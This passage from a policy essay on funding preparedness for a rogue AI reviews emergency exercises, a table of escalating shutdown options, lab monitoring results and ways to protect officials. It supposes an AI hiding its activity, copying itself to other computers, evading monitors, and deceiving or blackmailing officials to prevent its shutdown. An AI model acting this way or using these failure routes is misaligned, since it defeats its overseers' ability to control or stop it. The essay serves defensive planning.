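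Governments have done some preparation too. CISA ran two AI exercises in June and September 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the National Security Agency and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, with observers from four allied countries. The exercises led to a January 2025 guide to sharing information about AI-related cyberattacks. The guide would help with an AI that breaks into computers, but it isn't a plan for regaining control of that AI. RAND runs exercises with scenarios closer to a takeover, in which participants play the president's top security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis caused by advanced AI.

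China has gone further, at least in its official documents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, and The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese AI safety framework recognises the danger of an AI escaping control and copying itself.

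AI companies are also reportedly making contingency plans and rehearsing for a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). So a donor can no longer assume that nobody else will pay for planning. But a company will plan mainly for what it can do itself, and governments let plans go out of date. The US plan for major cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

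Philanthropy can pay for outside experts to write and test plans, but it can't give an agency legal powers or keep its staff on call. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, had about $10 million in 2025. Egan and colleagues estimated that it needed $59.2 million a year for 100 staff, outside contracts and computing. The difference is nearly 30 times what the Founders Pledge fund granted in 2025.

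### Shutting down the computers

An advanced AI system may run on many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe six increasingly drastic responses in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*:

| Response | Who would act | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The AI's developer or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing |
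| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Cut the data centre's internet connections | Network companies | Somebody misses a connection |
| Cut the electricity | Power company or government | Backup generators take over |

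Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power today. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If the system can move to other computers before anyone finds it, cutting the power probably won't work. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, which is a much weaker system than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

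AI companies have begun to pay for the early responses. OpenAI overhauled its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). An AI monitor alerts staff when another system seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can tell within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that cuts off a customer's AI agents from the credentials they need.

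This weakens Chaver's claim that nobody outside the AI safety community was likely to defend against rogue AI, but it doesn't show that the companies' defences are good enough. Anthropic tested monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at each. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Paying for more outside tests like METR's is unlikely to reduce what a company spends on its own defences, because a company can't test itself independently.

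The later responses depend on data centres, network companies and utilities, which have much less reason to prepare. A power company gains nothing from rehearsing how to disconnect a large customer, even if the rehearsal protects everyone else.

Proposed laws deal with only part of this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). California is considering a similar requirement and has appointed four experts to advise on it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues criticise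 current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

That leaves useful work for a donor with a modest budget. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials would need to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls the mechanism for doing so and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Lawyers and engineers could answer many of these questions in advance, then test the answers in a drill with a willing data centre. If each such project cost about as much as the CNAS grant, Founders Pledge's fund could have paid for more than 40 with the money it had available in December 2025.

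Other methods would take too long to put in place to stop a takeover that came soon. In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, so that withdrawing it would stop the system. Scribner reports that versions of this technology exist but would have to become harder to bypass. Countries would also have to cooperate to get it into all advanced chips, and chips already in data centres would keep working without it.

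### Protecting the people who decide

A hostile AI system might try to prevent a shutdown by persuading, deceiving or blackmailing the people who could order one. Founders Pledge therefore suggests training important officials to resist manipulation, but the $156,770 grant was for work on detection and response, not this training. Intelligence agencies already try to protect officials from bribery and blackmail by foreign spies, so counterintelligence budgets may cover some of the cost. A donor should ask those agencies what they cover before assuming the work is neglected.

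Buterin proposes giving people AI systems that run on their own computers and are loyal to them, to help them spot manipulation. Kokotajlo objects that, in the scenario, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. This form of hardening depends on progress in alignment, so funding it without alignment research makes little sense.

Simpler precautions don't have that problem. A government could require officials to confirm any order to stop or restart an AI system in person, or over a line the system can't access. It could also decide in advance which events trigger a shutdown, so that a persuasive message is less likely to change an official's mind. Such rules cost little to write, but only governments and AI companies can adopt them, so a donor's money would mostly pay for designing and testing them.
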